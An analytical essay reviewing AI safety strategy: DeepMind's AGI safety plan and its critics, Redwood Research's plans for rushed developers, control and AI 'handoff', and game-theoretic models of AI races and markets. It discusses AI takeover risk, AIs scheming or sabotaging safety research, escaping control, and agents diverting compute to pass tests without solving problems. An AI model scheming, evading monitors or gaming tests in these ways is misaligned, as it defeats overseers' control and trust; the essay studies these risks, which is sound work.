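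Shah also doubts that it makes sense to "have a plan" for superintelligence in the way many AI safety researchers mean it. He wrote that his own approach might be to forecast capabilities and risks some way ahead, work out how to address them, and repeat. He thinks the defences in the paper could extend to superintelligence, mainly those that train the AI to be aligned, but he expects surprises. A critic offered ten-to-one odds that projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had an early roadmap of their core problems and some plausible solutions. Shah replied that the paper is a roadmap by this standard.

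Another critic asked what happens when a technique fails. Much of the plan depends on amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work that is too hard to check alone, for example by pointing out flaws in each other's answers. The critic found no estimate of how likely this is to fail, and no account of what DeepMind would do if it did or whether it would then be too late to seek a pause in AI development. Shah agreed with this reading of the paper. He said it would be misleading to claim that DeepMind has no plan, but he wouldn't think someone who said so was misinformed. He guessed that the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, had no long section on what to do if the United Nations became deadlocked. The critic replied that the alternative in 1946 was obviously a return to an arms race, but that it is hard to guess what DeepMind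 would do.

The critic has the better argument here. When a technique fails, a developer can delay and lose ground to its rivals, or continue with weaker evidence of safety. Shah's method of forecasting and correcting works only if the developer takes the time to correct. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he argued that AI able to speed up capabilities research should speed up alignment research about as much, "as long as you're willing to spend compute on it". That proviso is almost exactly Dickens's sixth condition, and whether it holds depends on the company's priorities, which alignment research can't settle.

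### Who does the remaining work

Leaving out structural risks could be a sensible division of labour, provided somebody else works on them. Shah and colleagues call their technical work "only half of the picture" and describe governance as at least as important. They also explain how the two fit together. For example, if developers can train AI to follow almost any specification, regulators can write rules in ordinary, imprecise language and expect companies to comply.

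Google DeepMind announced the paper in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025). The announcement mentions two internal bodies, the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council, which assess risks and advise the company's teams. Outside the company, it mentions the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which developers share good practice, and government AI institutes, which collaborate on safety testing. It calls a coordinated international approach to governance "critical" but does not name anyone who is building one.

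This is a reasonable start on dividing the work of preventing misuse, because companies can agree on common safeguards through an industry body and the institutes can help test them. But it leaves the problem of a race between developers largely unaddressed, because DeepMind's councils have no authority over other companies and rivals can ignore shared good practice. Other researchers have developed threat models in which competition itself causes the loss of control, but none of the bodies in the announcement is responsible for preventing that.

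Shah seems to agree that governance, the other half, is in trouble. He told 80,000 Hours that AI may speed up technical research much more than governance, and that finding ways to accelerate governance is one of the two things he would do if he changed career. He had not worked on the problem and did not know whether anyone else had.

### Adoption by DeepMind and its rivals

Google DeepMind has not replaced the plan. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still call the 2025 paper the best place to read about their team's overall vision. Since publishing that paper, the company has added a roadmap for AI control and updated its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how it tests for dangerous capabilities and responds to them. The team now focuses more on putting safety measures into Google's products and internal systems. With Google's security staff, it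 has built monitors into AI agents that the company uses internally.

That shift fits the paper's preference for measures that work with existing systems, but it is slow. Shah told 80,000 Hours that Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to fluency in many languages, and that a change made for safety can unexpectedly damage any of the others. The company can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time. He advises outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile, and to show them exactly what to do and why it won't hurt anything else they care about. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarizes Shah's view as being that his team's bottleneck is implementation rather than ideas.

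One reader who praised the paper when it appeared had a less charitable explanation. He thought the main obstacle at DeepMind and Anthropic was getting leaders to accept moderately costly measures. From outside, it is hard to tell a company that finds safety changes difficult from one that doesn't want to pay for them. Either way, companies are most likely to adopt a cheap measure that leaves the rest of the product unchanged.

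Shah and colleagues acknowledge that if one developer guards against misuse and the others don't, an attacker can switch to a less secure AI. They hope that publishing their approach will help the industry agree on standards. Competitors should find it fairly easy to copy measures designed for today's training methods, but Shah and colleagues offer them no new reason to do so.

Shah doesn't expect voluntary promises to provide one, because he thinks companies can escape public commitments if they want to. He told 80,000 Hours that he would prefer outside auditors with real access to the companies, or detailed public scorecards that might lead developers to compete on safety. He was less sure that the audits were politically achievable at the time.

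## Research plans sorted by how much time a developer can spare

Google DeepMind's plan gives no figure for the delay the company would accept. By contrast, Greenblatt and Shlegeris at Redwood Research have, since early 2025, sorted possible futures by how much time, computing power and cooperation a developer will give to safety, and asked which techniques suit each one.

### Planning for developers in a hurry

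Their approach follows from Greenblatt's argument that companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases. To make one, a company would have to rule out scheming and protect its AI from theft by the most capable state hackers. Greenblatt thinks no company is likely to manage that if very powerful AI arrives within four years, particularly without severely reducing its own productivity.

AI might do some of the missing safety work. Greenblatt optimistically estimates that a developer could gain about six extra years' worth of safety research this way. The estimate assumes one year with AIs that make research three times as fast, another with AIs that make it ten times as fast, and a loss of half the benefit to delays and other friction. But about five of the six years come from the faster AIs. To trust that work, the developer would first need good evidence that these AIs weren't sabotaging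 it, which would require solving much of the problem of scheming.

Greenblatt also expects that a company would probably continue its work even if its leaders thought the work carried a 5% annual risk of existential catastrophe, though he expects some companies would pause if they thought the risk was above 50%. He sees less value in tests designed only to support a safety case, because a bad result might not change what anyone does. He prefers tests that could give outsiders clear evidence of danger or help a developer choose between techniques.

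Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025) describes four situations that a safety researcher might plan for:

- **Safety case:** the developer wants less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in their first year of use, and less than 5% even if they try hard to.
- **Rushed reasonable developer:** the company takes the danger seriously but is in too much of a hurry to be careful.
- **Rushed unreasonable developer:** the company is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them.
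- **Existential war:** the developer is fighting an enemy whose victory it considers as bad as an AI takeover.

He thinks competitive pressure will probably rule out the first. He worries that much safety planning still assumes a responsible developer with a substantial lead.

### Ten people with little influence

The essay's title refers to one version of the rushed unreasonable developer. This company occasionally talks about AI risk, but only ten of its employees are really concerned about misalignment. They have perhaps 3% of its computing power and very little political capital. Their safety measures must take few resources and must not make other employees' work harder, or the company will drop them. The ten can still use a complicated technique if they can handle the complicated parts themselves. Shlegeris thinks many control techniques allow this, which is one reason he works on them.

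The most useful research also depends on the state of the industry. If the careless company is ahead, Shlegeris suggests that responsible companies behind it should perhaps concentrate on research that the careless company can import, even if they do less to make their own AI safer. If several companies are equally advanced, the ten should concentrate on stopping their own employer from causing a catastrophe, and people at the other companies can do the research that benefits everyone. These recommendations are hard to reconcile with the charge of neglect, since they depend on the structure of the industry.

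Shah, who leads the DeepMind team, objected in the comments that almost every useful safety measure affects other people's work, since even asking another team for information interrupts someone. He conceded that the ten might be able to check records of the company's internal AI use after the fact, because this would cause fairly little trouble.

He also thought 3% of the computing power was too high a figure. Ten people among a thousand researchers are 1% of the staff, and the company would value their work less than its other research, so Shah estimated 0.3%. A reply defended the higher figure, arguing that some safety work, such as monitoring how staff use AI, obviously benefits the company in other ways. Shah didn't consider the number decisive, because he thought 0.3% was enough for useful work. He was more doubtful that the ten would be a well-chosen group with the political skill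 to get things done.

Another commenter suggested that the company might learn to avoid hiring people who worry about misalignment, or might move its most advanced work to a small, secret group. Ten determined employees could then do little to help. The scenario requires much less of a company than a safety case does, but the company must still tolerate those employees.

### Plans A to E

Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025) uses a longer scale of five plans, A to E. Each plan corresponds to a level of political will, meaning how much governments and companies are willing to sacrifice to reduce the risk.

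| Plan | Political will | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Countries cooperate closely to slow AI development | About ten years |
| B | The US government secures a lead and uses it for safety | One to three years |
| C | The leading company spends its own lead on safety | Two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside the company has some computing power but little support | Little or none |
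| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | None |

Plans C and D both prepare for a "handoff", in which people let AIs take over developing and aligning their successors. Under Plan C, the leading company uses its few months to make the handoff as safe as it can. Under Plan D, the small team tries to get useful safety research out of the company's AIs and to make a handoff at least plausibly safe. Under Plan E, there is too little effort for any of this, and the priority is to increase political will.

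Greenblatt put the risk that misaligned AI takes over at 7% under Plan A, 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. These are his personal judgements, and by July 2026 he had raised his estimate for Plan A to about 19% while leaving Plan D at about 45%. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk by 84% on the earlier figures and by 58% on the later ones. The estimates therefore suggest that he thinks political will matters a great deal, but they are weaker evidence of how much it matters.

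Despite the large difference in risk, Greenblatt concluded that people should mainly work on Plans C and D. He considers Plan A unlikely, and effort is worth more in situations that are more likely to arise. The head of one policy think tank objects that this treats political will as fixed, when people could work to increase it. The objection has some force, because if researchers all plan for Plan D, they may do little to avoid it. But Greenblatt also helped write *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and verify that each keeps to the agreement.

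According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the scenario describes the plans somewhat differently. Plan B includes sabotaging Chinese projects to gain time, Plan C is "Burn the Lead" and Plan D is a race to superintelligence. Plan S would shut down development altogether, but the scenario presents such an agreement as unstable and hard to get support for. Mowshowitz thinks the world is still mostly on Plan D.

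He also quotes Greenblatt as saying that Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but that pushing for something like it seems worthwhile. One reason Greenblatt gives is that even a partial version, with verification and openness about research, would achieve much of the benefit.

### How quickly a safety measure uses up a lead

Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival and adopts a safety measure that slows all its work by 20%. Over the next year it makes 9.6 months of progress while the rival makes 12, so its lead shrinks by 2.4 months to 0.6 months, or about 18 days. The rival catches up after 15 months.

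If a measure slows a developer by a fraction *s*, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/*s* months. A three-month lead would last five years under a measure that slows work by 5%, and three months under a complete halt. If the developer adopts two measures that each reduce its remaining speed by 20%, the total slowdown is 36% and the lead lasts just over eight months.

The timing of a measure therefore matters as much as how much it slows the developer down. If the developer uses the 20% measure only for the three months in which its AI is most dangerous, it loses 0.6 months instead of 2.4. If it were willing to lose the full 2.4 months, it could accept an 80% slowdown during those three months. A technique that seems too slow to use permanently may be practical for a short time, provided the developer can tell when the dangerous period has begun.

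This arithmetic assumes that the rival's pace doesn't depend on the leader's. But rivals learn from the leader's products, hire its staff and sometimes steal its work, so they may slow down when the leader does. The AI Futures Project seems to allow for something like this in its estimates, which Gan (2026) reports in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. It puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, but suggests that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

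A lead helps safety only if the developer can use the time well. Gan, an economist, models the lead as a deadline, with each stage of AI development required to arrive no more than a fixed number of months late. Gan assumes competition but does not include the rival in the model. The main unknown is how much protection a month of safety research provides.

In Gan's numerical example, which he fits to the AI Futures Project's judgements, a developer that puts all its computing power into safety research halves the danger from its models every 2.9 months. At that rate, a three-month lead is long enough to roughly halve the danger. If safety research is half as productive, the danger falls by about 30% in that time.

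The example also limits the risk of catastrophe to about 1% a month. To get its most advanced model below that limit, the developer needs 5.8 halvings, or about 17 months of full-time safety research. No lead in Plan C is that long, so the developer would have to do a good part of the research before it paused. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in this way. The figures mainly illustrate that, depending on this productivity, a three-month lead might reduce the risk a great deal or very little.

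### Better techniques and larger budgets

Shlegeris explained the reasoning behind much of this work in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026). In his model, someone who wants more safety can either improve the techniques, so that the developer gets more protection while giving up the same amount of usefulness, or increase the safety budget, so that the developer gives up more usefulness. In the example above, a researcher who finds a way to get the same protection with a 5% slowdown has improved the technique, and an employee who persuades the company to accept the 20% slowdown has increased the budget.

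The model suits two situations. In the first, that of the rushed reasonable developer, the company shares the researcher's values and beliefs but can't slow down much, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and the company thinks letting it catch up would be disastrous. In the second, which Shlegeris calls limited political will, the company cares less about the danger but makes concessions to people who care more. For example, if valuable employees threaten to quit, the company might agree to any changes they choose, up to a limit on the total burden. In both cases, the people choosing the measures want as much protection as they can get for a given burden, so less burdensome techniques lead directly to more safety.

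An uncomfortable consequence is that research that makes a reasonable developer's AI more capable also gives the developer more time for safety, because it gets further ahead of its competitors. Shlegeris notes that this effect is weaker than it looks because discoveries spread between companies. Any developer could also use this argument to justify going faster, including one that would not use the extra lead for safety.

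A commenter pointed out that a perfectly reasonable developer would already weigh the danger from its own AI correctly against the danger from everyone else's. If outsiders pressed it to spend more on safety, it would fall too far behind and the total danger would rise, though better safety techniques would still help it. Anyone who campaigns for larger safety budgets therefore believes that real developers are not fully reasonable, which seems a safe assumption.

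Shlegeris thinks the model fails when the pressure comes from people whose beliefs differ from the researcher's. The company then tries to satisfy those people, which may have little to do with making AI safer. If staff are angry about a safety issue they haven't thought through, the company will do whatever calms them with the least effort. Outside assessors concentrate on dangers they can explain to their audience. Lawmakers have to choose measures in advance, prefer ones they can verify, and face lobbying from the companies.

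In these cases he recommends asking which measures are politically feasible. That depends on cost, but also on how easy a demand is to understand, who happens to like it, and whether anyone can check that the company has complied. He also favours techniques that work even when a company isn't sincere about them. This is another reason he is interested in control, which he thinks outsiders can test more reliably than alignment.

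A legal limit on the annual risk of AI takeover would avoid the problem, because companies would have a reason to meet it as efficiently as possible. Shlegeris considers such a limit implausible because he expects companies to impose risks of 10% or 20% a year, and he thinks governments that believed this would take much more drastic action. If a regulator does set a limit and a company claims to meet it, he expects to conclude that the company's risk assessment is wrong.

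The AI Futures Project has nevertheless proposed a limit of this kind. Gan reports that its example is a 1% existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. That adds up to about 11% per company over a year, which is in the range Shlegeris expects regulators would find "totally insane", so his doubt seems well founded. A government would probably want a much lower limit if it accepted the assessors' figures, and would have little reason to set any limit if it rejected them.

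Shlegeris says thinking from a company's point of view was useful, because company staff often complain that safety researchers make impractical suggestions. But he worries that it has biased him towards the best uses of "weak influence" and away from ways to change how companies behave. He is now less keen on relying on ten insiders and more interested in pushing companies to make larger sacrifices. Elsewhere he has said that misalignment once seemed to require fundamental insights, but he now thinks about 40 fairly easy measures would remove much of the problem. Over the same period, he has sharply lowered his estimate of how many measures companies have the time or willingness to adopt.

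Critics of alignment research allege almost the opposite bias, that researchers ignore competition, which may lead them to design measures that no company will pay for. Researchers who take competition as given may instead ask for too little, and companies can then cite the modest request as evidence that they are doing enough. Shlegeris has not measured how much this affected Redwood's work, but his change of emphasis suggests that he takes the possibility seriously.

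### A plan for a responsible leader

An alignment roadmap published with *AI 2040* shows what Redwood's approach looks like as a full plan. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* (2026) credits its ideas to Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project. The two describe the roadmap as a very rough draft. It is mostly about Plan C and begins with two assumptions:

- **A responsible leader:** the company in front will take very costly actions to reduce the risk of AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months. It still leans towards proceeding, and will accept a large risk to improve its chances of winning.
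- **A lead of 1 to 12 months:** other companies, American or foreign, will overtake it within that time if it stops.

The company should prepare before AI greatly speeds up research. Once AI makes research labour about three times as productive, the company should concentrate on preventing its AIs from causing harm and on getting useful safety work out of them. It should pause when its AIs are capable enough to take over research and strategy, if it can also make them trustworthy. It should use most of its lead for alignment work during the pause, then hand over to the AIs.

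Greenblatt and Larsen recommend a late pause because more capable AIs can do more safety research per month. But the company can't use its entire lead on the pause, because the AIs that take over the work will also need time to proceed safely. Greenblatt and Larsen assume the company can control its AIs until the pause begins. If it can't, pausing earlier may be safer, but they would accept some extra danger at that stage in exchange for more time later.

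They also identify a case in which slowing down would put American companies at almost no competitive disadvantage. If Chinese developers advance mainly by stealing American models and methods, they slow down when American companies do. The American companies could then match the pace that China would manage alone and gain a lot of time for safety research without losing their lead. Poor security, which is normally a danger, would reduce the competitive disadvantage of slowing down early.

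Competition continues to matter after the handoff. If alignment turns out to require little extra time and few other resources, the leader can share its methods and rivals will probably use them. If it still requires a lot, rivals that are racing hard will refuse to use them, and the leader must stay ahead of those rivals, persuade governments to restrain them, or sabotage them. The size of this alignment tax therefore determines the final outcome as well as what the leader is able to do before then.

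The leader could also stop and let its rivals overtake it, then devote everything to safety research and offer the results to whichever company is in front. Stopping would show governments that the company believed in the danger. Greenblatt and Larsen think chief executives would almost certainly refuse. They also recognise that a company has an interest in believing the usual argument against stopping, which is that a less careful rival would not use the research.

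Greenblatt and Larsen write that a takeover by misaligned AI is "arguably the most likely outcome" of following the plan, and they expect "something much less reasonable" to happen in practice. They guess that companies will increase capabilities too quickly and never decide on a handoff, and that people will simply become too slow to follow what their AIs are doing. The responsible leader is close to an idealised developer in its motives, though not in its resources. Greenblatt and Larsen use it to work out the best use of a short lead, and say they don't expect to see such a developer.

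### Whether companies would spend AI labour on alignment

Plan C depends on a company putting its AIs to work on alignment just when they are most valuable for other things. Dickens, who criticised the chain of conditions in DeepMind's plan, doubts that any company will. He points out that AI companies already employ many human researchers but assign only a small share of them to alignment, and he expects companies to treat human-level AIs the same way, with almost all of them working on capabilities. He predicts that the leading company, with a rival at most a few months behind, will say it can't spare its AIs, and will keep saying so until its AI is powerful enough to kill everyone.

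A company might answthat today's AI is not dangerous enough to justify such a change, and that it will change its priorities when the danger is real. Dickens is skeptical because he thinks companies are already behaving recklessly.

One commenter replied to Dickens that a small share might be enough. If a company always spends 5% of its resources on alignment, its alignment workforce becomes more capable as its AI does, so alignment could keep pace with capabilities. Alignment may even gain more from AI labour than capabilities research does, because it is currently limited more by a shortage of researchers than of computing power, and some of it is theoretical work that needs no computing power. The commenter still thought that a pause of a few years at roughly human-level AI would greatly improve the situation, but considered it unlikely.

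Dickens accepted that 5% might be enough but thought it probably wouldn't be. He also noted that the point about theoretical work is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view that safety research requires frontier AI systems. If Anthropic is right, alignment researchers will need more and more computing power for experiments and will have to compete for it with the people building the next model.

The reply shows that alignment work can succeed without most of a company's AI labour, but it doesn't explain why the share would stay at 5%. Another commenter suggested that companies might fund alignment only as far as misalignment visibly holds back their progress. They would then fund fixes for an AI that ignores instructions or writes faulty code, but much less work on scheming, because an AI that hides its aims successfully causes no visible trouble until it acts. Dickens's test is whether a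 company puts safety ahead of capabilities now, while that still requires comparatively little sacrifice.

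## Races and markets as formal models

Researchers can also use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to study how much a company will spend on safety when a rival is close behind. Game-theoretic models use explicit assumptions instead of guesses about particular companies, so we can see which assumptions lead developers to neglect safety or spend on it.

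### A race to build the first AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early model that later papers on AI races regularly cite. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can get ahead by skimping on precautions. The model has five symbols:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to *µ*.
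- *µ* is the highest capability a team can have. When it is large, differences in ability matter more than skimping does.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins the race. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so once a team has won, only its own precautions affect the risk. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care whose AI succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

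Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the position of AI researchers, who know their resources but not how hard the problem is.

All the teams then face the same decision and choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster for nothing. That costs it *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

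*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If *µ* is at least *en*, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*). When *µ* and *e* both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

The calculation changes if teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team needs to consider only its lead over the second, *Δ*. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team would have to choose *s* − *Δ* to overtake it. The second team would get *s* − *Δ* by overtaking and *s*(1 − *e*) by letting the leader win. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if the leader's safety level is *Δ*/*e* or lower, so the leader chooses *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

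The table gives the chance of disaster in each case, averaged over the capabilities the teams might have.

| Teams | *µ* | *e* | Capabilities unknown | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

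Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk, or leaves it at zero. More surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. A team that learns it is weak knows it can win only by skimping on safety, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has to skimp to stay in front. Knowing everyone's capability can be more or less dangerous than knowing only one's own, depending on the model's other parameters.

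Extra teams usually add to the risk. Similarly, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing an industry among more firms moves its resources towards speed, according to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). But Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With *µ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because with more teams the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

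The model also includes the alignment tax, though not under that name. Complete safety lowers a team's score by one point. If researchers found a way to halve that reduction, it would have the same effect as doubling *µ*. For two teams with maximum enmity, the risk would fall from 50% to zero if capabilities are unknown, and from 67% to 42% if they are public. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little about *µ* beyond favouring kinds of AI for which skimping on safety brings little advantage. But safety techniques that lower the score less have the same effect as raising *µ*, so the model provides a fairly direct argument for research that lowers the tax.

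### When a laggard gambles

In the public version of that model, a close race is always more dangerous than one with a clear leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a close race can be the safer one. They model two states racing to use a technology such as AI weapons. Unlike Armstrong's teams, the states can wait and learn.

Each state understands the technology at level 1, 2 or 3, and in each round it has some chance of moving up a level. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it without risk. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both get −1 after a disaster. Stafford and colleagues keep *e* below 1, so each state would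 rather lose than suffer a disaster.

A simplified version of the laggard's decision shows why it might gamble. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits, an outcome worth −*e*. If it deploys now, it has a 35% chance of winning, a 15% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of failing harmlessly and then losing. Deploying is therefore worth −0.15 − 0.5*e*, which beats waiting whenever *e* is above 0.3. If the laggard had first caught up with the leader, it could have deployed an equally powerful system that it understood better, perhaps with a 5% chance of disaster.

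The total risk can therefore fall when a laggard catches up. Stafford and colleagues find that this happens when enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning, so the most dangerous rival may be one that is behind but still able to win. If enmity is only moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits, and the risk rises as it catches up.

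In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up 338 participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each unsafe choice raised the chance that a participant who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. People chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and also after their opponent had chosen it.

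The effect of falling behind is weak evidence, though. Contrary to the experiment's preregistered predictions, participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han found the effect of race position in a later, exploratory analysis, where it was barely significant in one version (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). The effect of the opponent's last move was much more robust. The participants also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

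### When safer technology raises the risk

Stafford and colleagues also show that improving a technology's safety can make a disaster more likely. They call this risk compensation, in which people who had avoided a dangerous option start to use it when it becomes somewhat safer.

In one of their examples, enmity is low (0.3), one state is ahead, and the cautious version of the technology carries a 5% chance of disaster each time a state deploys it. If the most powerful version carries a 22% chance, both states wait while one is ahead, and they use the cautious version if the laggard catches up. The race then has about a 4% chance of ending in disaster.

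Now suppose safety research reduces the danger of the most powerful version from 22% to 16%. Both states then deploy it immediately, and the chance of disaster rises to about 17%. Even if more research reduced the danger of each deployment to 5%, the total chance of disaster would still be about 5%, slightly higher than before the research began.

When the trade-off between safety and performance is more severe, the technology therefore does more harm if states use it, but the danger may also deter them from using it. When enmity between states is high, they are more likely to be using the most powerful version already, so safety research has less caution to undermine and is more likely to help. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the improvement is large, or work on the safety of a less powerful version so that states will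 choose it instead.

This is close to Casper's worry that alignment work could lead companies to build more dangerous systems. The model doesn't show that this happens in practice. Its result depends on states knowing the risks accurately and being close to the point where the danger stops deterring them. The example above also concerns a particular kind of safety research, which makes the reckless option less dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, research makes caution less burdensome, which never increases the risk. Some real techniques may do both. A method for monitoring an untrusted AI, for example, makes precautions less burdensome for a company that would have used the AI anyway, but could also persuade a more cautious company to start using it.

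### When rivals restrain each other

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety levels once and can't respond to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-maximising firms can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

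Each firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate *α* and shrink with its rival's at rate *β*. If both firms race instead of slowing to the pace of safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). When the rate of disaster is constant and below this amount, they race, because the extra profit outweighs the danger. A firm that slows down alone gives up more profit growth, (1 − *g*)*α*. If the rate of disaster is above this second amount, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

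Between the two figures, both racing and restraint are possible. With *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and *g* at 0.5, this range runs from 0.5 to 1 disasters per unit of time. Both firms would prefer to slow down together, but neither gains by slowing down if it expects the other to race. Firms with identical technology and profits could therefore race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

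Faster safety research makes restraint easier in this model, because firms gain little by outrunning research that moves almost as fast as they can. If *g* rises to 0.9, the range falls to between 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to make firms hold back.

Knowledge of rivals also helps here, whereas it is harmful in *Racing to the Precipice*. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint then survives only if the delay before release is short. Using a different model, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge, except when even a small advantage makes victory much more likely. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the smallest advantage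 guarantees victory, which may partly explain why information is so dangerous in that model. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models could therefore reduce the risk if companies can respond by slowing down, but could increase it if companies see only that the race is close.

### Customers and misaligned products

All of these models assume that safety slows a developer down. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that a race to the bottom requires only that spending on responsible development adds less to speed than other spending would. Some safety work also makes a product better, and customers can reward a company for it. They can, for example, replace an assistant that ignores instructions or promotes its maker's interests.

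In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) model a user who consults AI systems from several companies, none of which wants exactly what the user wants. They prove that the user can still do about as well as with a perfectly aligned AI if some weighted combination of the companies' aims comes close to the user's own.

Their example is a doctor choosing between AI advisers provided by drug companies. Each adviser wants patients to recover but also favours its own company's drug. Suppose there are two companies and the doctor always prescribes one of their drugs. If we average the two advisers' aims, their biases add up to the same amount whichever drug the doctor picks, so only the patient's interest affects the choice. Neither adviser is aligned, but each has to give good advice to compete with the other.

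The result also holds if the user tests every AI and uses only the best one, which is closer to how a business chooses a supplier. Collina and colleagues supported their main assumption by having a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under an original prompt and up to 100 reworded versions of it. A weighted combination of the judgments from the reworded prompts matched the original judgments much better than those from any single reworded prompt. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the theory to many users who want different things. These users are easier to satisfy when companies can adapt their models to each one.

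Competition doesn't correct a bias that every company shares. If all drug companies wanted doctors to prescribe more drugs, no average of their aims would remove that preference. Competition also helps only if the user can tell how well each AI will serve them. In the version of the model where the user picks one AI, each company commits to how its AI will behave, and the user can work out how good the results will be. An AI that behaved well during a trial and differently afterwards would violate that assumption, so customer choice offers little protection against scheming.

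They also have limited reason to pay to protect other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes harm to third parties as a typical market failure, because a product's development cost doesn't include its full cost to society. A customer may reject an AI that writes faulty code but accept one that writes excellent code and slightly raises the risk of a disaster for everyone.

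### Wages and prices as discipline

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, examines another way that markets could restrain misaligned AI, through wages and prices. The firms in his model use AI rather than race to build it, and he leaves customers' choice between AI providers to future research.

Each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent can use it for productive work or divert some to a task its owner doesn't want, such as passing tests without solving the underlying problem. The agent values both the firm's profits and its score on the unwanted task. It chooses the diverted amount *b* to maximise

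*m* × profit + *ψ* log(1 + *b*/*b*₀)

*ψ* is the weight it gives to the score, *b*₀ controls how quickly extra diversion becomes less rewarding, and *m* is the share of profits the firm expects to keep. *m* is below 1 because diversion across the economy raises the chance of a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output.

If agents everywhere divert more capacity, workers get less support from useful AI work. They become less productive, firms want fewer of them, and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to return some capacity to it, because they care about profits. This reduces diversion but doesn't necessarily eliminate it.

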